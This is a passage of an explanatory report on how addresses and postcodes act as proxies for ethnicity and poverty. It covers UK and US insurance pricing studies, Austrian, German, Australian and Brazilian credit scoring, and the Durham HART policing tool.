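If almost every variable correlates with a protected trait, a ban on proxies would leave insurers with little to base prices on. Tschantz accepts this, and it is a serious problem for defining proxies by correlation. The problem is less serious for Lindholm and colleagues, who keep such variables in the model. Diabetes, for example, predicts health costs and is more common in some ethnic groups. An insurer could still charge for the illness, but not for any ethnicity inferred from it. According to *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026), EU guidelines similarly permit true risk factors that correlate with gender.

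Fagan proposes a simpler rule. If two models predict repayment equally well and only one uses ZIP codes, the lender should use the other. The lender then doesn't have to decide whether ZIP code is a proxy in some absolute sense, but the rule gives less guidance when dropping ZIP codes makes the predictions worse. Prince and Schwarcz warn that banning the obvious proxies does little by itself, because the software will use less obvious ones instead.

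A more practical difficulty is that an insurer has to know some customers' ethnicity to keep it out of the prices. US lenders mostly may not ask about ethnicity, but they can choose to collect the information to test themselves for discrimination. Few do, according to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022), possibly because they fear that the data would help people who sue them. Tsanakas and his colleagues have developed a version of the correction that needs the information from only a small subset of customers, according to City St George's, the university that Bayes belongs to. The Markup reports a suggestion that insurers could offer discounts to customers who disclose their ethnicity. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the correction to data in a privacy-protecting form.

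Even complete records would not always be enough. If no members of group D live in an area, the insurer has no evidence of what they would cost to insure there. It could assume that the difference between groups is the same as elsewhere, but it could not check. Evidence is scarcest where segregation is strongest, which is also where postcodes reveal most about ethnicity and the correction is most needed.

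Insurers may also object that corrected prices are subsidies. By the traditional standard of *actuarial fairness*, a premium should equal the expected loss. Customers in area X cost £540 on average but would pay £510, so each customer in Y would in effect contribute £30 to one in X. A rival that kept its ordinary prices could win over customers in Y by charging them £420, and the first insurer would be left losing £30 on each customer in X. This is a form of *adverse selection*, in which an insurer is left with customers who cost more than they pay.

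That threat is much weaker if every insurer has to make the correction. The Markup describes a study of French car insurance data in which consumers were better off overall when the whole market used such methods, although the study also found that fairness rules can be costly, depending on the type of market or rule. Ordinary prices also contain subsidies, since people outside group D in area X already pay £80 more than they are expected to cost. But the correction makes prices less accurate. In the example, the average difference between price and expected cost rises from £32 to £50. If the law forbids pricing by a trait so that everyone shares the risk that goes with it, the resulting subsidy is intended.

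### Is poverty different?

The arithmetic is the same if group D consists of people on low incomes. But poverty is usually not a protected characteristic, and Fagan notes that US universities may consider applicants' socioeconomic status even though it correlates with race.

Some of the reasons for protecting other traits also apply to poverty. Prince and Schwarcz list sharing risk and preventing stereotypes among the goals of anti-discrimination law. A careful but poor driver has as much reason as anyone to object to paying for the claims of people who resemble her. But income is sometimes relevant to the decision itself. It affects whether a borrower can keep up repayments, so a lender that averaged it out would approve some loans that people couldn't afford. That argument is much weaker for motor insurance, because being poor does not in itself make someone crash.

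Where income matters, a lender can usually ask for it. It has little excuse for guessing from the postcode, since the area measures that Jerrim tested were often wrong. Asking would help people with good incomes in poor districts, but it would expose people in rich districts who are poorer than their address suggests.

It can also be hard to say whether a postcode stands in for poverty or for race. As Fagan describes, discrimination lowers the average socioeconomic status of Black Americans, so poverty is one of the ways race affects other outcomes. Suppose claims depend on income alone. If an auditor adds race to a model that lacks income, the weight on the postcode will probably fall, which suggests that the postcode is a proxy for race. A second auditor, whose model already includes income, will find that adding race changes nothing. Both auditors' work is sound, but they disagree about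 whether to count an effect of race that runs through poverty.

Regulators in Washington State tried to restrict credit-based insurance scores because of concern that the scores stand in for race and socioeconomic status, according to *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025). But Prince and Schwarcz cite a 2017 study, which Schwarcz co-wrote, that found one car insurer's credit-based scores were not a proxy for income. A variable that looks like an obvious stand-in for poverty may not be one, so the suspicion has to be tested on each insurer's own data.

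## Does risk explain higher insurance prices in some neighbourhoods?

Car insurance costs more in the parts of England where many residents belong to ethnic minorities. Consumer groups and the regulator agree on this, and insurers do not deny it, but the reason is disputed. If drivers in those areas cost more in claims, insurers have a defence for charging them more, though the strength of that defence depends largely on whose claims figures are used.

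### The British dispute

Phillips and Webber (2016) made an early version of the accusation in *Ethnic Penalties in Motor Insurance Premiums*. They put the extra cost at over £450 per motorist in inner London. They found a gap in affluent areas and in areas with average fear of car theft, and concluded that ethnicity was the cause. However, fear of theft is a weak substitute for claims records.

In March 2022 the charity Citizens Advice published two figures that people often confuse. Among 18,000 people who had asked it for help with debt and reported what they spent on car insurance, people of colour paid an average of £250 a year more than white people. Separately, researchers carried out 649 mystery shops, requesting quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes. Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where more than half of the residents were people of colour.

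*Ethnicity penalty adds £280 to car insurance costs* reports that mystery shopping by Citizens Advice found no significant difference in price between customers with different names, which suggests that the higher prices were tied to the address rather than the customer. White residents of the expensive postcodes pay more too, but Citizens Advice calculated that only 2% of white people in England lived in such areas, compared with 26% of people of colour.

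The charity also said that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the difference. In one comparison, average quotes for a low-crime area where most residents were people of colour were over twice those for a mostly white area with far more crime. But eight postcodes are far too few to separate the effects of four risk factors from those of ethnicity, or from one another. Insurers also consider many other factors. In *What to do about discriminatory pricing?*, Cook and Mendes da Costa (2023) list other explanations that came up in the charity's talks with the industry and regulators, such as on-street parking and the distance to the nearest mechanic. Nobody had shown them a statistical analysis of whether these explained the gap.

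BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, ran a much larger test in 2024. According to Motor Finance Online, it compared quotes at 6,000 addresses, with all other driver details unchanged. Quotes averaged 33% more in the most ethnically diverse parts of England than in the least diverse. Zafar's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* reports that two nearby areas in the test had similar crime and accident scores but average quotes of £1,975 and £2,796. Claims could still differ between the two areas, because the scores don't measure factors such as repair costs or fraud.

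The Association of British Insurers gave much the same answer each time. In a reply printed in Insurance Edge's *ABI Responds to Accusation of Race Bias on Premium Pricing* (2022), it said that insurers never use ethnicity and that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same if everything else is equal. The mystery shopping supports this. But it does not explain why insurance costs more in some postcodes than in others, or show whether postcode is partly a proxy for ethnicity.

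*Popping the Bonnet*, which the charity published later in 2024, found that the gap had grown to £307. This updates the £250 figure rather than the £280 one, because it again compares debt clients. According to the FCA, the analysis covered 20,495 people and adjusted for gender, age, income and disability. It did not adjust for claims or for where people lived. It therefore shows how much more people of colour in this group paid, but not whether they cost more to insure. People who seek debt advice may also differ from other drivers.

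### The FCA's study

Unlike outside researchers, the FCA could see the price of each policy and what the insurer expected it to cost. In December 2025 it published an analysis of policies from 2019 to early 2024, from insurers with 57% of the UK motor market. The FCA started with 12.6 million records and kept 6.1 million after removing those that were incomplete or hard to compare. The records did not include ethnicity, so the FCA matched each policy's postcode to its LSOA and instead used the share of residents there from minority ethnic backgrounds in the 2021 census.

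Premiums rose with that share, and so did expected claims cost. To separate the two, the FCA used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effect of each known factor while letting every LSOA have its own price level for reasons the data do not reveal. In Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England*, the central result is:

log(premium) = 0.832 × log(expected claims cost) + 0.178 × minority ethnic share + other terms

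The other terms cover the customer's age group, how long they have held the policy, whether it renews automatically, the combination of insurer and policy type, whether the area is urban, and the LSOA's own level. The model accounts for about 83% of the variation in the logarithm of premiums.

The second term gives the difference in premium that remains between two areas with the same expected cost and the same values for everything else. Going from no minority ethnic residents to 100% adds roughly 18% to the premium. The FCA converted its results into pounds for seven places, shown here with a recalculation that applies the 0.178 to each place's own average premium.

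| Place | Minority ethnic share | Average premium | Unexplained (FCA) | Unexplained (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 | £4 |
| Milton Keynes | 19% | £455 | £12 | £15 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 | £20 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 | £20 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 | £38 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 | £50 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 | £46 |

The FCA's amounts come to about 64p per percentage point everywhere, although a logarithmic model implies that they should be a percentage of the premium. The FCA may have applied the 18% to one standard premium of about £360. Either way, the unexplained part is small compared with the unadjusted gap, which was almost £300 in Luton. The unexplained part is larger in the most diverse neighbourhoods than these averages suggest. In an LSOA where 80% of residents are from minority ethnic backgrounds, the coefficient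 implies a premium about 15% higher than in an all-white area with the same expected cost.

Reynolds, then interim director of insurance at the FCA, writes in the regulator's commentary *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that price differences are "overwhelmingly explained by the differences in risk between different areas". Reynolds says the FCA probably can't know what causes the rest. Insurers may take account of motoring convictions outside their claims models, or divide their overheads unevenly. They may also charge extra for uncertainty where they have few customers to learn from. In that last case, residents pay more because the insurer knows little about their area, rather than because they claim more.

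The regression may also adjust for too little risk. If expected claims cost is an imperfect measure of the risk that insurers price, some ordinary risk will show up as an effect of ethnicity, so the 18% that remains is not an estimate of discrimination.

### What expected cost leaves out

The more serious problem is that adjusting for expected claims cost may hide unfair price differences. Insurers estimate that cost themselves, with models that may already use the postcode. If they do, the adjustment removes any price difference that comes from the postcode's effect on the estimate, whether fair or unfair.

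Half of the £120 gap between the invented insurer's prices in areas X and Y, in the discussion of proxies, came from who lived there rather than from the place. If this insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the FCA's regression would find no unexplained gap. The method can detect a mark-up over modelled risk, but not a fault in the modelled risk itself, such as the one that discrimination-free pricing is meant to correct.

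The regression also compares customers of the same insurer who hold the same type of policy. Suppose a cheap insurer quotes high prices in diverse areas to avoid business there, and residents go to a more expensive insurer that charges everyone alike. These residents pay more than people elsewhere, but the more expensive insurer's records show no gap between areas. Mystery shopping would detect this because it collects quotes given to people who never buy.

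For the same reason, drivers who gave up their insurance are missing from the data. The FCA removed about 768,000 records because the policy had been cancelled. Citizens Advice, in *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year*, reported that people of colour were three times as likely as white people to cancel. It is unclear how much this affects the results, since people also cancel when they sell a car. In the cleaned data, the expected share of customers from minority ethnic backgrounds was 12.4%, compared with 18.3% of the population.

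The FCA tried to find out what explained the insurers' figures by adding local crime, accidents and deprivation to the model. These factors made little difference, partly because the data were sparse, so the FCA left them out of the model and plotted them instead. Expected claims cost rose strongly with the number of crimes in an area and with the share of residents on low incomes. Crime is an obvious reason for theft and vandalism claims. The link with low income is harder to interpret, because poorer areas could have older cars or busier roads, or insurers could be using poverty as a sign of risk in their models.

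The FCA describes its analysis as "descriptive and not causal". It examined how prices vary with expected cost, but not why expected cost differs between groups.

### Expected against actual claims

One way to check the insurers' models is to compare the claim costs they predicted with what the insurers later paid. If the models overestimate costs by more in diverse areas than elsewhere, people in those areas pay for costs the insurers never incur.

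The FCA compared insurers' predicted claims costs with recorded claims. Predictions were higher nearly everywhere. The gap was slightly larger in the tenth of areas with the highest minority ethnic share, mainly because of some outliers, and broadly constant across the other 90% of areas. As a percentage of the expected cost, the overestimate shrank as the minority ethnic share rose. This is the study's best evidence against the suspicion that insurers greatly exaggerate the risk in diverse areas, because it checks their predictions against recorded claims.

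The claims data are poor, however. In 53% of cases the actual cost was missing or zero. Many zeros are genuine, because most drivers make no claim in a given year, but the FCA could not distinguish these from claims that the insurer had not yet paid or had failed to report. According to Barakov and colleagues, expected costs averaged £329, while recorded costs, including handling, averaged only £210. If the missing claims are spread unevenly between areas, the comparison could mislead in either direction. The FCA had wanted to rerun its regression using actual instead of expected costs, but found that the data were not good enough.

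It also repeated the comparison without the zeros, the years in which a driver made no claim. Actual costs then rose faster than expected costs as the minority ethnic share increased, which would fit with higher premiums. This version deserves little weight because it shows that individual payouts are larger in diverse areas, but not how often drivers there claim, and a premium has to reflect both. For example, a driver with a 10% chance of a £4,000 claim has an expected cost of £400, but the average payout is £4,000 once the years without a claim are removed.

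Even if predicted claims matched actual claims perfectly, that would show only that the average for each area was right. In the invented example, the averages were exactly right, but people outside group D in area X still paid more because of their neighbours' claims.

### The American evidence

In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports compared car insurance premiums with insurers' actual payouts by ZIP code in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. Their study did not depend on insurers' predictions, as the FCA's regression does. They reported that some insurers charged up to 30% more in minority neighbourhoods than in other areas with similar accident costs. The industry replied that insurers do not collect information on race and set prices by risk. The payouts were averages across all insurers, so a company may have charged more in an area because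 its own customers there claimed more than most.

More recent work has concentrated on home insurance. For *Redlined*, a report for an association of American consumer groups, Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues (2026) used 216,151 quotes for the same typical homeowner and 20-year-old house in 32,978 ZIP codes. They classified each ZIP code by its largest racial or ethnic group. The policy cost an average of $3,184 a year in white areas, $3,684 in Black areas and $4,134 in Hispanic areas. They then adjusted for other differences between places.

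| Adjusted for | Black areas pay | Hispanic areas pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% more | 30% more |
| State | 12% more | 9% more |
| State and weather risk | 15% more | 14% more |
| All of these, plus age and density of housing, and number and size of claims | 10% more | 11% more |

Most of the Hispanic gap disappears in the second row, because many Hispanic neighbourhoods are in states such as Florida and Texas, where home insurance is expensive for everyone. About a tenth remains in both columns after every adjustment. This remainder is harder to dismiss than the raw gap because the controls include real claims. It is also larger than the unexplained amounts in the FCA's table.

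But the claims data are weak here too. According to the Consumer Federation of America's method notes, claims figures were missing for 23% of ZIP codes, so the researchers estimated them statistically. The claims date from 2018 to 2022, while the quotes are from 2024. A few years of claims give only a rough measure of a ZIP code's risk, especially where the main danger is a rare hurricane, so controlling for them leaves part of the real difference in risk unexplained. The method doesn't prove that an area's racial make-up causes its premiums, as the notes acknowledge.

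According to the averages in those notes, insurers in white areas paid claims on 5.47% of policies a year at an average of $18,989, or about $1,039 per policy. The equivalent figures are $1,281 in Black areas and $1,065 in Hispanic ones. Claim costs per policy are therefore about 23% higher in Black areas than in white ones, which is more than the 16% difference in premiums, but only 3% higher in Hispanic areas. These claims reflect the houses people own and the cover they bought, so they do not match the standard quotes exactly. Still, they make it hard to say that the raw premium gap for Black areas exceeds the difference in claims.

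State figures vary widely and are not adjusted for local risk. Black areas pay 74% more than white ones in Michigan and 32% less in North Carolina. Hispanic areas pay 58% more in Florida, an average of $5,014 a year, and 6% less in Texas. Florida's insurance regulator denied that racial discrimination drives the differences (Rabb, 2026, *Hispanic Neighborhoods in Florida Pay Much Higher Premiums, Consumer Group Says*). Its position is reasonable for the 58% gap, since many of the state's Hispanic neighbourhoods are around Miami, where hurricanes are a serious danger, but hurricanes do less to explain the gap in Michigan.

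In Pennsylvania, the gap for Black areas is 57%, or $1,048 a year. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Homeowners in Black neighborhoods are paying more for insurance* (2026) calls Pittsburgh "a troubling example". A study of Delaware, New York and Pennsylvania, reported in the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *New Research*, found that low-income neighbourhoods also paid 24% more per dollar of cover. Repair costs may explain part of that difference. A burst pipe can cost as much to repair in a cheap house as in an expensive one, so the cheap house needs a higher premium for each dollar insured.

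Cornelissen and colleagues cite a car insurance study by the District of Columbia's insurance regulator that had some similar findings. The study estimated drivers' race using BIFSG, the method that overstated the gap for Black drivers in the North Carolina test.

None of these price comparisons includes people whom an insurer discourages from applying, which it can do while charging the same price everywhere. According to Cornelissen and colleagues, Maryland's insurance regulator found in 2025 that Erie Insurance had given its agents undisclosed incentives that discouraged sales in mostly Black communities, particularly in Baltimore.

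### Pricing by place or sharing the cost

If the risk really is higher in some places, insurers say that residents there should pay more, on the principle of actuarial fairness. If a fifth of customers live in a district where claims average £600 a year and the rest live where they average £350, a single price would be £400. The first group would save £200 each and everyone else would pay £50 extra. Some of those paying extra would be poorer than the people they were helping. In Florida, a single price for the whole state could leave a family in a modest inland house subsidising the owner of a beach villa.

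Prices can also influence what people do. Expensive cover discourages building on a flood plain, and a discount for locked garages encourages drivers to use them. This works when the customer can do something about the risk. Someone who already lives on a street with many car thefts can fit an alarm, but she can't reduce the number of thieves, and it makes no sense for her to move house to save £200 a year.

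The principle also can't settle which information an insurer ought to use, which is what the two sides disagree about. An expected loss depends on what the insurer knows. In the earlier example, a customer outside group D in area X has an expected cost of £540 if the insurer knows only her area, and £460 if it also knows her group. A price based on either figure is actuarially fair on the information used.

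Pricing by risk already involves some pooling, because every premium is an average over a group of customers and insurers merge postcodes into zones. Cornelissen and colleagues want states to forbid territories as small as a ZIP code, so that more communities share the cost of bad luck and local danger, which they see as a main purpose of insurance. Larger zones would narrow the price gaps between neighbourhoods, but they would also hide real differences in risk, and a resident just inside the boundary of an expensive zone would gain nothing.

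As with corrected prices, if only one insurer pooled risk, it could lose low-risk customers to its rivals, so the rule would have to apply to the whole market. Few customers could then avoid the pooled price by going without insurance, because British drivers must have it by law and American mortgage lenders require home cover. People who can choose how much cover to buy might still buy less.

Reynolds proposes instead that industry and government reduce the cost of claims. Fewer thefts and cheaper repairs would lower premiums without making some customers subsidise others. But this would take time, and until it worked, people in areas where insurance is expensive would keep paying more.

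## How does an address affect credit, contracts and housing?

An address matters most when a lender knows little else about the applicant. In the invented example of areas X and Y, the postcode added no information once a lender had seen someone's repayment record, but without that record the lender could use only the area's average. Young people and recent immigrants often have no repayment record.

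Credit agencies gather data on people and sell scores to businesses. One of the main Austrian agencies receives data mostly on unpaid debts, so it has no payment history for most adults, including people who have paid every bill for thirty years. Having no bad debts is a good sign, but about nine in ten people have none, so it doesn't help a model rank them. The model has to rely on what the agency knows about everyone, chiefly age, sex and address.

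These scores affect more than loans. Huertas writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that few people in Germany get a phone contract, a rented flat or a mortgage without a check by SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) describes an Austrian whose phone company refused to extend her contract, a dispute that reached the EU's highest court.

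### CRIF's scores in Austria

The credit agency CRIF has 9.7 million records in Austria, a country of about nine million people, and scores people from 250 to 700. CRIF says it has payment data on only about 10% of the population, according to noyb's *CRIF has a ‘score’ for almost everyone in Austria* (2025). The privacy group noyb says that CRIF scores the other 90% mainly on address, age and gender, and that it will score someone who isn't in its database using only the details in the client's request.

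In June 2025 noyb asked for volunteers who would let it request their data from CRIF. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) reports the first results, from 2,440 people and more than 28,000 scores. People had an average of 11 or 12 scores each because CRIF had sent scores to many different companies, so the sample has far fewer people than scores.

The Swedish payment company Klarna appeared to be CRIF's biggest customer. Other buyers included Erste Bank, the phone companies Magenta and Drei, the electricity supplier Verbund and the online shop Zalando. Some property companies and law firms had also looked people up, without any credit contract or purchase on account to explain it.

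Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), recounts a lower court's finding that a mail-order firm could automatically refuse to let a customer with a poor credit report pay by invoice or in instalments. That customer can still pay up front, but someone refused an electricity contract has no such easy alternative. In an earlier dispute over a refused electricity contract, noyb says, CRIF gave a man 446 points while telling him that it stored no personal data on him.

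CRIF disputes much of this. Its data protection expert, Ingrid Francisco, says in News.at's *Datenschützer von Noyb klagen Kreditauskunftei CRIF* (2026) that people without negative reports always get a "positive", middling score that lets them take part in economic life unhindered. Francisco says the score also uses other information, such as how often people move, how many email addresses and phone numbers they have, and how long they have been in the database. She adds that women score higher because statistically they pay more reliably.

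Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told parliament that it received only isolated complaints about entries in credit databases. This may be because the scores rarely cause trouble, or because people turned down by, for example, a phone company never learn that a score was involved.

Moving house can count against a person wherever they move. In a 2018 case on the legal database Jusline, an Austrian credit agency had no negative payment data on a man but still calculated his probability of default. The agency said that frequent changes of address within a short time are associated with a higher risk. Such a rule may well be accurate on average, but it penalises tenants on short leases, who don't always choose when to move.

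### Age or address?

It is unclear how much the address counts, and noyb's statement of September 2025 is inconsistent about it. The statement reports that age "appears to have the greatest influence", with scores rising by about 2.6 points per year of life, but also quotes Schrems as saying that scores rest primarily on address data and that age and gender have only a minor influence.

The volunteers' average score was 523 in Vienna, 519 in Graz, 513 in Linz and 530 in the rest of Austria. Women averaged 547 and men 522. By comparison, each year of ageing changes the score by 2.6 points.

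| Comparison | Gap in points | Equivalent in years of age |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of Austria and Vienna | 7 | 3 |
| Rest of Austria and Graz | 11 | 4 |
| Rest of Austria and Linz | 17 | 7 |
| Women and men | 25 | 10 |
| One person at two addresses (largest gap reported) | 150 | 58 |

The first three rows suggest that address hardly matters, while the last suggests that it can outweigh nearly a lifetime of ageing. Both can be true because city averages hide differences between streets, and noyb found large differences within cities. The 150 points, a third of the whole scale, come from individual cases, such as a person who moved from Vienna to Carinthia. These cases show how much an address can affect a score, but not its usual effect. To measure that, researchers would have to compare many people of the same age and sex at different addresses, or run the same person through CRIF's system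 at many addresses.

The volunteers also differ from Austria's population. No place in the data has an average above 530, so the overall average can't exceed 530 either. Women average 547 and men 522, so men must account for at least 68% of the scores (unless noyb calculated the two sets of averages differently). This imbalance makes the city averages a poor guide to Austria as a whole. It matters less for testing whether an address changes a score, since CRIF presumably applies the same formula to volunteers and everyone else.

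The same uncertainty applies to a favourite example of noyb's, the 540 points that CRIF gave the billionaire Dietrich Mateschitz. Schrems calls this score slightly below average, but it is above the average for every place listed in the volunteers' data. It is still an odd score for a man who was once Austria's richest. He had died by the time of the test query, but the database listed him as alive.

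### Does the score predict missed payments?

In *Kreditauskunftsfirma vor Gericht*, Dax (2026) reports Schrems's claim that noyb compared the scores with the volunteers' real finances and found no significant correlation. If so, the score is a bad measure of how well off people are. CRIF told Dax that the score doesn't assess a person's creditworthiness and only estimates the probability that a payment will fail, although its website offers businesses a "precise" check of creditworthiness.

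CRIF has a point about the test, because many people with little money pay every bill and some rich people don't. A score for missed payments should be tested against missed payments, but noyb's sample is too small to do this well. If 2% of people miss a payment in a given year, 2,440 volunteers would include about 49 who did, far too few to compare neighbourhoods.

CRIF is much better placed to run this test, since it has millions of records and is told about debts that go to collection. In a letter to its clients, CRIF called its score "highly effective" and scientifically grounded but gave no figures. According to noyb, CRIF had published no data to validate the score as of June 2025. So neither side has shown whether people at low-scoring addresses miss more payments, or whether any difference remains among people of the same age and sex. Even if they do miss more, most of them probably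 pay, so the score would be a weak basis for refusing any one of them.

### The case against CRIF

On 9 June 2026 noyb filed for an injunction against CRIF. According to Dax, the injunction concerns people whom CRIF scores without any data on their payments, so it directly challenges scoring by address and age. A separate class action for damages was to follow later in the year. noyb expects a long legal battle and, if it wins, about €500 for each person. CRIF says it has a legitimate interest in assessing credit risk and doesn't need people's consent.

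Austria's Supreme Court ruled on a related question on 12 August 2026, holding that credit agencies may not collect personal data from address publishers that hold it for marketing. A Viennese lawyer had brought the three cases independently of noyb, whose *Supreme Court* (2026) reports the ruling. Under EU data protection law, a company generally can't take data gathered for one purpose and use it for a quite different one.

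According to noyb's *CRIF case shows* (2026), one publisher, AZ Direct, sold CRIF more than 7 million address records and couldn't say where it had got them. Other publishers took names and addresses from public sources such as the land register. That register also shows who owns property, which would be relevant to a credit check, but noyb says only names, birth dates and addresses went into the ratings.

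CRIF says it uses the publishers' data only to identify people, not to calculate scores. In December 2023 it announced that it no longer used AZ Direct's addresses to assess creditworthiness, according to BIIA's *CRIF Austria says injunction action by noyb Austria is without merit*. The rulings concern where CRIF got its addresses and do not settle how much an address may count in a score. A shop that requests a score normally has the customer's address already. If CRIF can score people from the request alone, as noyb says it does, it could keep scoring by address even after deleting every record it had bought.

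People may also find it hard to learn what their street contributed to their credit score. In June 2026 the administrative court held that the general statistics an agency feeds into a score are not in themselves personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. The man who requested the statistics had argued that they were linked to his age and place of residence. The court did not decide whether people can obtain such statistics through a separate right to an explanation.

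### A Brazilian model with payment records

*An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring* (Vilarino and Vicente, 2020) suggests that address can matter even when payment data is available, so better records alone may not remove its effect. Vilarino and Vicente built an experimental model from 98,698 real Brazilian records, with ten inputs that covered age, credit and financial history, payment habits and the first three digits of the postal code. Three digits cover an area larger than a neighbourhood and smaller than a state. The model estimated whether a person would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment of over 100 reais within a year, as 34.5% of the people in the data did.

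The researchers trained the model on the records from 2017 and tested it on those from early 2018. Given one person who defaulted and one who didn't, it ranked the defaulter as riskier 74% of the time. The postal code was among its most important inputs, even though the data also included people's credit histories.

To measure the code's influence, they used *SHAP values*, which divide a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model has two inputs, location and payment record, and predicts a 34% risk for someone without using either. Adding location alone raises this to 38%, the record alone to 50%, and both together to 60%. Location therefore adds 4 points when it is added first and 10 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 7 points. With ten inputs, the method averages over every possible order.

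Vilarino and Vicente averaged the location values for each postal area and compared them with the 2010 census. The averages had a correlation of 0.83 with the share of residents who did not describe themselves as white, so that share accounts for about 69% of their variation. The model's overall predictions had a correlation of only 0.48 with the same share. An auditor who looked only at those predictions would have seen a much weaker link with race than the location values had.

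Researchers changed the postal codes of people in São Paulo state, where 36% of residents are non-white, to codes in Bahia, where 78% are, and kept everything else about each person the same. The credit score fell in 99.8% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how far the scores fell, so it doesn't show how many people would have lost a loan.

In another test, the researchers replaced the postal code with the area's non-white share and retrained the model. The two models performed almost identically at every threshold. This is the study's strongest evidence that the postal code was standing in for race, but it isn't conclusive. Brazil's whiter regions are also richer, so an area's average income might have worked just as well. The data also didn't record individuals' race, so the experiment can only suggest that the disparity it found between places also exists between people of different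 races.

At any threshold, a lender would also wrongly reject a larger share of reliable payers in the North, Northeast and Central-West than in the whiter South and Southeast. Even an accurate model would produce some of this gap if default rates differ between regions, and the researchers warn against reading too much into this kind of measure. But a reliable payer in Bahia is still less likely to be approved than an equally reliable one in São Paulo.

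No lender used this model, and over 40% of the records came from São Paulo state. The test with the replaced postal code compares two ways of using location, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a lender would lose by leaving location out.

### Equifax, a Finnish lender and SCHUFA

Equifax, Australia's largest credit agency, with data on nearly 20 million people, uses postcodes in its credit scores. Among other factors, it considers how other borrowers in the same postcode have repaid, according to an ABC News report cited by the mortgage industry magazine MPA. Equifax says that postcode data forms "a small component" of the score and that its statistical analysis found the data relevant to credit risk.

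A small component can still decide an application near the threshold, as it did for the loan applicant who missed out by 15 points after losing 25 for her area. It can also raise the borrower's interest rate if the lender sets rates by score. On a home loan of A$600,000, an extra quarter of a percentage point adds about A$1,500 in interest in the first year. A poor postcode can therefore make it harder to move elsewhere, and Amy Pereira of the consumer group CHOICE objects that where people live now shouldn't affect where they can buy a home later.

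In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that the lender Svea Ekonomi had discriminated against a man when it refused him credit for building materials he wanted to buy online. The company had scored him only on his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, using statistics on how other people paid. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not looked into his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the company from continuing the practice, with the threat of a €100,000 fine. Because the address was only one of four inputs, the case is stronger evidence about judging people by group averages than about addresses.

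On 17 March 2026, the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a credit score that does not use address. The score is based on 12 published criteria, which replaced about 250 pieces of data. They include unpaid debts, the age of the customer's oldest credit card and oldest credit account, recent credit enquiries and the customer's age. Someone with no payment problems gets 264 of the 999 points for that alone.

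SCHUFA had long played down the role of address in its older scores. According to the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, place of residence supposedly didn't affect these scores, but apparently did count when no other information was available. This is the same fallback as in Austria, although SCHUFA normally has much more information about people.

According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that 83% of consumers stay in the same score class under the new system, while 9% move up and 8% move down. It also says that the new score predicts well and that its clients' tests confirm this. These reports suggest that an agency with good payment data can do without addresses, but they don't isolate the effect of removing the address, because SCHUFA dropped many other inputs at the same time.

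By March 2026, only about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's older industry scores had switched to the new one, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Lenders can also add area data to their own models. The new score no longer penalises people for their neighbours' behaviour, but newcomers to Germany still start with few points because several of the criteria give more points for a long history.

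### Language models

A landlord or lender can now give a language model a whole application and ask whether to accept it. The model reads the address and may have learned associations with the place from its training text. No list of weights shows how much the address contributed to the answer. To find out, a tester would have to submit the same application with different addresses, much as mystery shoppers did with insurance quotes, and repeat each version because the answers vary.

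There is little evidence from tests that change the address. Some of the best-known experiments on mortgage decisions and housing advice changed the stated race of the applicant or home seeker instead. They can show whether a model treats people differently when their race is stated, but not how much an address would change its answer.

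## How have addresses been used in policing and welfare checks?

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used a tool with two address inputs to help decide which suspects could avoid prosecution. It developed the tool, called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), with the University of Cambridge and began using it in 2016. After an arrest, a custody officer decides whether to charge the suspect, grant bail or deal with the case outside court. HART was meant to inform that decision by forecasting the suspect's offending over the next two years. "High" meant the suspect was forecast to commit a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, "moderate" meant only less serious offences, and "low" meant none.

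A moderate rating could work in the suspect's favour because it could make them eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that offered help with problems such as addiction, homelessness and poor mental health. People who completed the programme avoided a criminal conviction. According to *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, people rated high or low could not join. An address could therefore exclude someone by raising their rating from moderate to high, or make them eligible by raising it from low to moderate.

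The custody officer still made the final decision. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, told a UK Parliament committee in December 2017 that officers sometimes went against the forecast, but she had no figures on how often.

### Inside the Durham tool

HART was a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees that vote. Each tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether the suspect is under 25 or has a previous arrest for violence, and the answers lead to one of the three bands. The band with the most votes became the forecast. The trees differ because software builds each one from a random sample of past cases and considers a random selection of inputs at each step. HART had 509 trees, built from about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012.

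*Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) lists all 34 inputs. Twenty-nine described the current arrest or the person's past offending. Three were age, sex and the number of police intelligence reports on the person. The last two came from the address. One was the first half of the postcode, such as DH1, with a separate value for each of the 25 most common in the county. The other was the Mosaic type, Experian's label for the kind of neighbourhood or household, also limited to the most common ones.

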